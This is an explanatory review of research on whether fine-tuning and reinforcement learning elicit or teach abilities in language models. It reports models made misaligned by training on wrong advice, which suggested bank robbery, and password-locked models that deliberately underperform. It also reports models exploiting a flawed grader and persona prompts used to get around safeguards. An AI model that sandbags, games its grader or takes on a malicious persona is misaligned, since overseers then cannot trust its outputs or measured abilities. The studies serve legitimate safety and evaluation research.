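Wang and colleagues found that wrong advice has the same effect as insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on any of the wrong sets made the model misaligned, as measured by 44 test prompts, while fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. One model trained on wrong car maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

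The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones. This is indirect evidence about knowledge, because an error can count as evidence of bad character only if the model can somehow detect it. GPT-4o apparently could, even while learning to give such answers. However, the answers may also have carried other traces of the instruction to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

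Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only scores, which contain much less information than written examples, so the researchers suggest that training drew on something already present in the network. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. Training on 200 benign examples was enough to realign a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Such quick changes in both directions look like elicitation, but the experiments measured malice, which may be easier to change in a persona than mathematical ability.

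### Finding personas inside the network

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. Of 2.1 million features, they singled out ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues add that this feature is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

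*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces such features to their likely sources. In four open models, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for personality traits, which they called persona vectors. As with Karvonen's skill vector for chess, adding a persona vector to the network's internal state brings out the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, the traits included evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate (make up facts). Prompts and fine-tuning both change activity along the same vectors, as one would expect if fine-tuning selects characters much as a prompt does. *Tracing Persona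 Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from an early stage of pre-training still control the same traits in the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that base models represent emotions as well as post-trained ones do.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied where the Assistant fits among other characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, under five different prompts, and the researchers averaged its internal states over the answers that fitted the role. They calculated the direction along which these averages differed most.

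This direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default Assistant was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average state minus the mean of the other roles' average states. Moving a model away from the Assistant along this axis made it more likely to take on another identity. When told to be a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally gave its own, but with this change it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

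The researchers also added the axis from post-trained models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. The base models therefore already had a direction for helpful, professional people, and post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely on top of it.

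This doesn't show that post-training selects an expert, because the experiment wasn't designed to measure skill. Its questions were about attitudes, for example towards people who take credit for others' work. The roles closest to the Assistant included generalist and interpreter, and neither implies exceptional ability. In all three models, "amateur" was near one end of the second most important direction, and the Assistant was somewhere in the middle. But that direction isn't a scale of skill, because in Qwen and Llama swarms and hives were at the other end.

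One of their tests did measure performance. Whenever the internal state of Qwen or Llama fell below a minimum position on the axis, the researchers raised it to that minimum, so that the model couldn't drift too far from the Assistant. Harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence hardly changed, but the researchers had chosen the settings partly to keep those scores stable. Technical questions also tend to keep a model close to the Assistant anyway, so the method had little room to raise scores. A more informative test would be to move a base model towards the Assistant and see whether it solves more problems.

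### Where strict conditioning fails

Taken strictly, the idea that fine-tuning is conditioning means that a post-trained model still only predicts text, with an updated estimate of who is writing. Marks and colleagues find this too strong, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose Claude's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, its base model typically gave each result about half the probability. If post-training had changed only the model's estimate of what the Assistant is like, its predictions for the coin should not have favoured the task the Assistant prefers.

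Post-trained models also contain some features that their base models lack, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. The new features often relate to behaviour specific to chatbots, such as refusing requests.

Still, post-training leaves much of the original predictor intact. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) suggests that training strengthens some of the effects personas have on a model's answers and weakens others, but generally does not reverse them.

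Even a character that developers deliberately put into the pre-training data may not show in a model's default behaviour. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), one model was trained on persona data from the start of pre-training. When pre-training ended, it scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models emerged only after post-training. The experiment tested values rather than skills, but it shows that pre-training can leave something in a model that its default behaviour barely reveals, as proponents of the elicitation view claim about skills.

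### The character's mistakes and the model's

Marks and colleagues connect the persona selection model to ability mainly through their example of a base model that can write good code but often doesn't. If the Assistant is a character who writes good code, selecting the Assistant brings out an ability that the base model has but wouldn't show when playing other characters. Some failures have other causes, and their discussion of mistakes helps to tell these cases apart.

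Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may have believed it too. A chatbot's mistakes can likewise come from the character the model is portraying or from gaps in the model's own knowledge. When a chatbot miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the likely reason is that the underlying model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, so the Assistant gets it wrong even though it is portrayed as clever.

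In the formula for both views, an intended mistake comes from the weight given to each writer, and an unintended one comes from the model's estimate of what a writer would say, so selecting a persona can correct only intended mistakes. *R²A* (2026) uses nearly the same formula and calls the two steps persona selection and persona realization. It compares selection with the best persona for the task, and realization with an ideal performance of that persona.

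A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth, even though the model still has the information. To check whether a model has a fact, researchers could ask for it in another character's voice, or look for it in the model's internal state, as Jiao and colleagues did with chess concepts. If neither method finds the answer, a different persona is unlikely to help.

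### Why the selected persona need not be average

A model that imitates people can imitate an unusual one. The sabotage example showed that consistent evidence can favour a rare character over a common one, and the same reasoning applies to skill. Suppose one writer in a thousand is an expert who is right 99% of the time, and the rest are right 80% of the time. Fifty correct examples in a row raise the probability that the writer is an expert from 0.1% to 98%.

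This works only if the examples are hard enough. When everyone gets a question right, a correct answer doesn't help distinguish experts from typical writers. The examples must also contain few mistakes. Each correct answer multiplies the expert's odds by about 1.24, but each wrong one divides them by 20, because experts rarely make mistakes. If more than about 7% of the examples are wrong, the evidence favours the typical writers, however many examples there are. Karpathy's worry about data labelers is therefore reasonable when their answers contain ordinary human errors, but weaker when developers check the answers carefully.

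The selected character can also be a composite. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant combines many character types, and Marks and colleagues say that post-training establishes, among other things, that the Assistant is "especially knowledgeable and helpful". Some of its intended traits rarely appear in any document. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to be comfortable with being switched off and able to coordinate with copies of itself, which few people or fictional characters have had to do. The company's constitution for Claude, which describes the character it hopes to create, is partly an attempt to give the model a new type to draw on.

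None of this guarantees skill, since a language model may give nearly all of the weight to a great expert and still be unable to work out what that expert would write. Personality traits may be easier to combine than knowledge. A model can probably play someone both patient and blunt without having read about such a person, but the small models of Abreu and colleagues struggled to combine two facts from different sources. The persona selection model therefore removes one reason to expect average performance, the assumption that imitation must aim at a typical person, but it does not establish how capable the language model itself is.

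### What more reinforcement learning may change

If a character from human writing is limited to roughly human ability, the persona selection model will become less accurate as chatbots improve. The tool-calling example shows that an Assistant can have at least some knowledge that no human character had, although that knowledge is only of a syntax, which is much simpler than a new scientific method.

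Marks and colleagues argue that networks tend to reuse what they already have, so post-training should adapt existing characters before it builds anything new. But with more post-training, a model can learn more from scratch and will resemble its base model less, so they think the account may become less accurate. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players from randomly initialized networks that saw no human games, so their skill did not come from a persona. It is unclear how much current post-training teaches models, and the two studies Marks and colleagues cite, on encryption schemes and chess puzzles, support opposite conclusions. Personas may also fit less well when an AI works in settings unlike any human's, for example with genomic data or with hundreds of factories at once.

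Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the persona selection model predicted chatbots' behaviour any worse after 2025, a year in which post-training grew substantially, but they judged this intuitively and did not measure it. They also point out that text about earlier chatbots enters the pre-training data of later ones, which gives new models an existing AI character to build on. The most skilled writer in a model's training data may therefore be another model. Anyone who holds the average-persona view would then have to count that model among the typical writers or explain why they don't.

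The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that the persona selection model is roughly true of current systems, but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. No document shows how a superintelligent AI with good values behaves, so a model that reaches that level through reinforcement learning must extrapolate, and it may do so differently from a person who grew wiser. One commenter replied that a model's motives would probably persist, since nothing would make it switch characters on becoming superintelligent. The essay also makes a point about skill. A simple way to reason is to propose an answer, write "wait", propose a different one, and pick the best after several rounds. Reinforcement learning can improve every step, and little of this depends on the Assistant's persona, although the persona can influence which answers the model proposes and accepts. For example,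 kindness would stop a robot that wants coffee from choosing to kick a baby out of the way, but it wouldn't help the robot find a shorter route to the coffee machine.

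## Testing whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Two models can each score 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, one because it lacks the ability to answer the questions and guesses, the other because it has the ability but imitates someone who guesses. If fine-tuning then raises both scores to 90%, the scores don't show which model had the ability before training. Some researchers address this problem by building models whose abilities they know in advance and checking how much of the ability training recovers. Others measure how much information a model absorbs as its score rises, since learning a new skill should take more information than showing an existing one.

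### Strong models trained to answer like weak ones

On the average-persona view, a base model writes like a typical person by default. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built an extreme version of this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained capable models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these locked models without the password. Each model's score with the password was the ceiling, so the researchers knew how much ability there was to recover.

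In their terms, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating single words from French can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

They used four main tasks. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

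| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining bugs in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

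Without some training, the Pythia models often made no real attempt at a task, so Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned them to imitate the strong model, using a tenth of the problems. This step also served as a control for whether the fine-tuning itself taught the skill. Pythia-1B remained very bad at mathematics after training on about 1,250 problems, so this number of examples was not enough to teach the skill to a small model that lacked it.

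### One good answer can be enough

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the missing performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU, where an answer is one letter, the model needed a few hundred. With enough good demonstrations, the models came close to their ceilings on every task except explaining bugs. For that task, the researchers had used reinforcement learning to train the strong model to write better explanations than the reference ones. When they fine-tuned the locked model on the strong model's explanations instead, it came very close to its ceiling.

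Bayes' rule accounts for part of the difference between long and short answers. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the weak writer is answering. If each token of a good solution is on average 1.2 times as likely to come from the strong writer, a 100-token solution multiplies the odds in the strong writer's favour by about 80 million. If the strong writer picks the correct multiple-choice answer 80% of the time and the weak writer picks it 25% of the time, a correct answer multiplies those odds by only 3.2.

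Even so, six such answers should overcome odds of 1,000 to 1, and the real model needed far more than six. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that single-letter answers are easier to memorize. A model that memorizes them can reduce its training loss without changing which writer it imitates. The prompt may also have made the model's ability on MMLU harder to unlock. It contained one correctly answered question, so the model had learned to answer badly even after seeing a good example.

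The researchers also fine-tuned on 512 good answers from a single subject or level of difficulty. In mathematics, this worked as well as using answers from the full range. On MMLU, the results varied by subject. They locked another model on both code and mathematics, and fine-tuning on good answers in one field could unlock the other, even when each had its own password. Programming solutions can hardly teach competition mathematics, so this is strong evidence that the fine-tuning changed which model the network imitated and not what it could do. But fine-tuning on good answers in a subject that had not been locked was not very effective.

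### Demonstrations by a mediocre model

Developers can't always get excellent demonstrations, so Greenblatt and colleagues tested weaker ones by fine-tuning the locked models on answers by Llama-7B, which is better than the Pythia models but worse than the locked models at their best. The locked models then did better than Llama-7B but stayed below their best performance, often far below it, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

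Neither view of post-training fully predicts this result. The strong average-persona view holds that a model can only match its labelers, but the locked models outperformed Llama-7B. They also recovered only part of the ability, whereas they would have recovered all of it if the supervisor only had to elicit it. The researchers think the locked models did better than Llama-7B because they could not fully imitate its errors, which is also a leading explanation of why strong models can outperform weaker supervisors.

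Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's abilities exceed those of the people who write its demonstrations, because nobody can then supply the good examples that worked so well in their main experiments. They apply the same caution to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to bring out knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The newer model might have had abilities that its predecessor's answers could not bring out.

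In one check, fine-tuning the locked models on the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, when it should have changed nothing. Some of the recovery may therefore have happened because any kind of training weakens the lock.

### Scores instead of demonstrations

Someone who can't write a good answer may still recognize one. To test whether this is enough to unlock the models, the researchers gave them only a score for each answer, 1 if correct and 0 if not. In one method, called expert iteration, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. They did this for 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 answers.

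Expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the ability to write code and explain bugs. They did much worse in mathematics, where the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which almost never finds a correct solution, so training had little to reinforce. Training made no progress when it started from a model that produced random tokens. Combining this training with mid-level demonstrations often led to high accuracy in fewer steps. A mediocre supervisor may therefore bring out more of a model's ability if they can recognize correct answers than if they can only give examples.

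These scores were always right, which is unrealistic for tasks such as writing fiction. Ye and Benton (2026) studied graders who make mistakes in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments, with stronger Claude models standing in for human experts. Training directly on the expert's scores with around 100,000 samples raised the results by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans.

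Ye and Benton then replaced the expert with a grader based on the model in training. At first the expert also rated the work more highly, but the expert's ratings began to fall within a few hundred steps as the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Even when stopped at its best point, this training recovered only 8% of the improvement for stories and 39% for plans. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's written feedback worked much better. For stories, the model then recovered about 80% of the improvement with as little as a twentieth of the expert samples, or all of it with a third. For plans, it recovered all of the improvement with a tenth of the samples. Graders trained only on the expert's scores were much easier to exploit.

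Unlike the locked models, these two had no known ceiling, so the gains could come from elicitation or teaching. For stories, some evidence suggests teaching. An automated prompt search with a budget of hundreds to thousands of expert ratings did not improve Qwen's stories at all. The same search recovered 25% of the gain for the experiment plans.

### How far locked models resemble ordinary ones

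*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested whether the results depend on the type of lock. It used models with ordinary password locks and models with a new kind of lock based on circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a network's internal state. On multiple-choice questions, prompts alone could recover the ability of both kinds of model. On code, only fine-tuning worked on the models with the new lock. Prompts with worked examples helped, and prefilling, where the researchers write the first words of the model's answer, also worked reasonably well.

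Steering with an added vector, which had worked well in Karvonen's chess network, failed on the multiple-choice questions. Steering and prompting can therefore both fail to bring out an ability that is certainly present. When both fail on an ordinary model, fine-tuning may still succeed, but we can't be sure that it revealed an existing ability unless we know the best performance the model was already capable of.

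A lock added by fine-tuning might also be unusually easy to remove. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks of 18 million parameters on an artificial task with 32 simple functions. The network received four digits and had to apply two or more of the functions in turn. The weak behaviour was to skip half of the functions, leaving the digits unchanged. Networks that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as networks that learned the task before the lock, but the number was still small.

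The larger problem is that password-locked models differ from ordinary base models in two ways. Researchers first trained the locked model specifically to be good at the task, then taught it a simple rule for when to answer well. In an ordinary base model, expert answers may be less prominent among the possible answers, and the cues that distinguish experts from other writers are more varied. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge both differences. Their results show how little training it can take to bring out a latent ability, but an ordinary latent ability could take more.

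### Training a handful of parameters

Another way to limit what training can teach is to let it change very little of the network. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that trained only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. For example, if full fine-tuning raised a score from 30% to 70%, recovering half the gain would raise it to 50%.

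A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 200 bytes, about as much as 200 characters of plain English text. Choosing the parameters at random also prevents the researchers from putting information into the selection. The gain followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, and this held across several kinds of task, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

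This is good evidence that much of what full fine-tuning adds was already available in the network, but not that all of it was. The half of the gain achieved this way may be the easier half, especially if the base model's low score comes partly from answering in the wrong format. The number of changed parameters also doesn't measure how much data the training needed to find good values for them. The size of the gain depends on the starting score, as it did in Morris and colleagues' experiment with 13 parameters.

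Some behaviours are simply easy to learn, so a few parameters might be enough even for a new one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) deals with this by using control models. It trains a random fraction of the parameters for 100 steps, checks the behaviour every 10 steps and divides each result by what training all the parameters achieves at the same step:

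R = result with a fraction of the parameters / result with all of them

It then does the same with control models of similar size that researchers believe lack the behaviour. Suppose R is 0.8 for the tested model. If R is 0.75 for the controls, the behaviour is probably just easy to learn. If it is 0.2, the tested model probably had a head start.

### Counting the information in the training examples

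*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* measures learning in bits. Unlike task complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, excess description length (EDL) can be calculated from ordinary training records. For n training examples,

EDL = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) − n × final test loss

The loss on an example is −log2 of the probability the model gives to the correct answer just before training on that example. The final test loss is the average loss on new examples after training.

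EDL can be interpreted in terms of data compression. Suppose Alice has n questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have copies of the same model. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, in which likely answers take fewer bits. They both train their copies on that answer, and then she sends the next one. The total length of her messages is the sum of the losses. The finished model would need n times the final test loss to encode n new answers. EDL is the total length of Alice's messages minus that amount, which is the part of her messages that the model has turned into better predictions.

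An invented example shows one way to tell training that reveals an ability from training that teaches it. Two models start with a loss of 2.0 bits on four-option questions, the same as random guessing, and each trains on five examples.

- The first model's losses are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and its final test loss is 0.2. Its EDL is 2.9 − 5 × 0.2 = 1.9 bits.
- The second model's losses are 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, and its final test loss is 1.0. Its EDL is 8.0 − 5 × 1.0 = 3.0 bits.

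A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 87% for the correct answer, and a loss of 1.0 to 50%. The first model absorbed less information and improved more, which suggests elicitation, while the second model's pattern suggests teaching. The comparison needs to include the size of the improvement because a model that has hardly learned anything also has a low EDL, so EDL alone would not distinguish elicitation from teaching.

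EDL also changes differently as the number of examples grows. Suppose training stops after one to five examples, and the test loss at each stopping point equals the loss on the next example (or the final test loss, after five).

| Examples | First model: EDL | Per example | Second model: EDL | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.70 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
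| 4 | 1.9 | 0.48 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.38 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

The amount per example falls from the start for the first model, since later examples add almost nothing, but rises for the second. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* gives one reason to expect a rise when a skill has many parts. If a skill has 50 equally common parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average for every part to appear. As the model learns more of the parts, the information from earlier examples starts to improve its predictions on new problems.

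One example can have a large effect if it shows which of several known tasks the model should perform. The same paper gives the question "What is 2 + 2?", for which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct. If a model can already produce all three, one example is enough to show which kind the user wants. This is close to the formula for both views, in which an example shifts weight between writers without improving any of them.

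### Tests on real models

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several families of models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's best performance.

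These results would be circular if a low EDL were the only evidence that an ability was latent. A more convincing experiment changed what the model knew beforehand. According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, first teaching a model multiplication with operator symbols made a later task look like elicitation instead of teaching, and reduced the information the model needed for that task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The later task stayed the same, so its difficulty can't explain the change.

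Another check is to shuffle the correct answers to four-option questions. Each answer is then random and takes about 2 bits to encode before training. New ones still take 2 bits afterwards, so EDL should be about zero. It did fall to nearly zero in the experiments, so the measure doesn't count memorized answers as a new ability.

When researchers train only a small part of a network, it starts to perform worse than a fully fine-tuned one once each trained parameter has to store too much information. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when training elicited an existing ability and more than 1 bit when it taught a new one. The reason for these limits is still unknown.

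EDL depends on the training method. A higher learning rate can change both the early losses and the final one, so comparisons between models need to use the same method. So far the theory covers fine-tuning on examples but not reinforcement learning. EDL also measures only how well a model predicts answers, so it doesn't show whether the model has learned the principle behind them or just a useful pattern.

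### How the answer format can mislead

Suppose we fine-tune a model to begin every reply with "The answer is" and then give the right answer. It can learn the opening from a single example, while learning to answer correctly might take thousands. If we measure the loss on the whole reply, the quick early drop from learning the opening can make teaching look like elicitation.

The second model in the invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the opening adds 8 bits to its loss on the first example and nothing after that. Its losses are then 10.0, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, and the final test loss is still 1.0, so EDL is 16 − 5 = 11 bits. Stopping after one example would give 8.2 bits. EDL per example therefore falls from 8.2 to 2.2 bits, as in elicitation, although the model is learning the answers as slowly as before. The drop in loss from 10 to 1 also looks impressive.

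The remedy is to count only the loss on the answer itself, which in this example restores the rising pattern from 0.2 to 0.6. This is harder when the answer is an essay or a long piece of reasoning, because the same words reflect both format and skill. Raghavendra and colleagues faced a similar problem with mathematics solutions and had to use another model to classify the errors.

A small drop in average loss can also hide real teaching when the new skill is rarely needed. If a model learns something entirely new that saves 1 bit per question on a twentieth of the test questions, the average loss falls by only 0.05 bits. Testing those questions separately would reveal the improvement.

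### Learning chess puzzles and ciphers

Chess puzzles and encryption schemes are good for testing whether fine-tuning can teach a new ability, because a base model may have little experience with either. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which small models appeared to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch, and another in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes (Guo et al., 2025).

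Other work on chess supports the idea that fine-tuning can teach. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned two small pre-trained language models, with 28 million and 125 million parameters, on 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples. The models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems. Models this small probably had little latent chess ability, and a million examples is far more than it took to elicit abilities from the locked models.

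*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) took Qwen2.5-7B, which is poor at chess, and trained it by fine-tuning on specially designed chess data and then reinforcement learning. The resulting model played better than leading open reasoning models. Several measures taken after fine-tuning, including the quality of the model's reasoning, predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. Much of what reinforcement learning achieved therefore seems to have depended on the earlier fine-tuning.

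However, a model can score well on puzzles without having learned chess. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters and no ability outside chess puzzles. On a large sample of beginner-level puzzles, it outperformed recent open language models trained on chess. The paper attributes KinGPT's success to pattern matching rather than a deeper understanding of the game. Other small models that do well on puzzles could also be matching patterns. They would still have learned something new, but it would be much narrower than the skill of a player who can solve the same puzzles.

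To decipher text, a model has to apply a rule that its pre-training data may never have contained. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tested this without any fine-tuning. It replaced words in a prompt's examples and questions, using either a consistent, reversible rule or an irreversible one. Models did better with the reversible rule. The difference was small but appeared in all six models and on all four sets of questions. The models must have worked out part of the cipher from the prompt, since that cipher existed nowhere else. They could do so only because they already had some general ability to find such rules.

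The results on chess and ciphers may differ because partial learning helps more with chess puzzles. A model can learn common chess patterns one at a time, and each helps even without the others, whereas a few wrong substitutions in a cipher can make a sentence unreadable. The amount and type of training also differed between these studies, so they don't settle how easily post-training can teach a skill in general. Measuring EDL on both tasks with the same model and training method would be a fairer comparison.

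## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each of the model's answers, for example by comparing the final number with a known solution. Developers use this method to train models that reason at length before answering. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

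### How the training works

In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight or more. The checker gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

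Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will produce a correct answer in fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight. Training therefore works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally, and Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models rarely did in mathematics.

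### Counting attempts with pass@k

To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers let it try many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a given problem on 5% of tries, its pass@1 on that problem is 5% and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. Training might raise its pass@1 to 90%, making it far more useful, without enabling it to solve any problem it couldn't already solve in 100 attempts.

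Two models with the same average pass@1 can differ in how many problems they solve given many attempts. A model that solves each problem on 5% of attempts has an average pass@1 of 5%, and so does a model that always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the rest. With 100 attempts per problem, the first model solves about 99% of the problems and the second still solves 5%.

Training can also make a model solve more problems than its base model when each gets one attempt, but fewer when each gets many. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems in a set of 100, and never solves the other 40. Training raises the success rate to 80% on 50 problems but leaves the model unable to solve the other 50. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 40%, but with 18 or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more problems on average.

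### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. The tests ranged from GSM8K's grade-school problems to AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American high-school students.

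The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every test. One base model started nearly 30 points behind and still finished ahead. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming and in problems with images, although most of their starting models there already had some post-training.

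They also trained a model themselves, and its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell. The fall was partly because the answers became less varied, but raising the temperature to restore the variety did not bring pass@256 back to its earlier level. On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved.

Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave different results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect new abilities, and in these experiments RLVR did not seem to add any.

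This is good evidence for the elicitation view, but someone who samples 128 answers without a checker doesn't know which one is right, so such a rare success has little practical use. It also doesn't meet the earlier definition of latent ability, which doesn't allow for hundreds of attempts. The case for elicitation would be stronger if researchers could get the better answers from a base model without a checker or further training.

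### Better answers from the same base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by changing how they sampled. Lowering the temperature makes a model favour likely tokens one at a time. Their method, power sampling, favours answers that are likely as a whole, by choosing each answer with a probability proportional to

p(answer)^α

where p is the base model's own probability and α is 4 in most of their tests.

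Low-temperature sampling and power sampling can favor different answers. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. A has one continuation, with an overall probability of 40%, and B has three, at 20% each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises the probability of each first token to the fourth power, which gives A a weight of 0.4^4 and B a weight of 0.6^4, so the model picks A only 16% of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, which gives A a weight of 0.4^4 and B a total of 3 × 0.2^4, so the model picks A 84% of the time. Voting on one character at a time can cause the same error in the chess models.

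Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated this choice. Their program writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the new version or the old one, favoring whichever is more probable under the base model. It repeats this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, so producing an answer takes about nine times as much computation.

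They compared the results with those of RLVR on tests including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The RLVR versions had been trained only on mathematics.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
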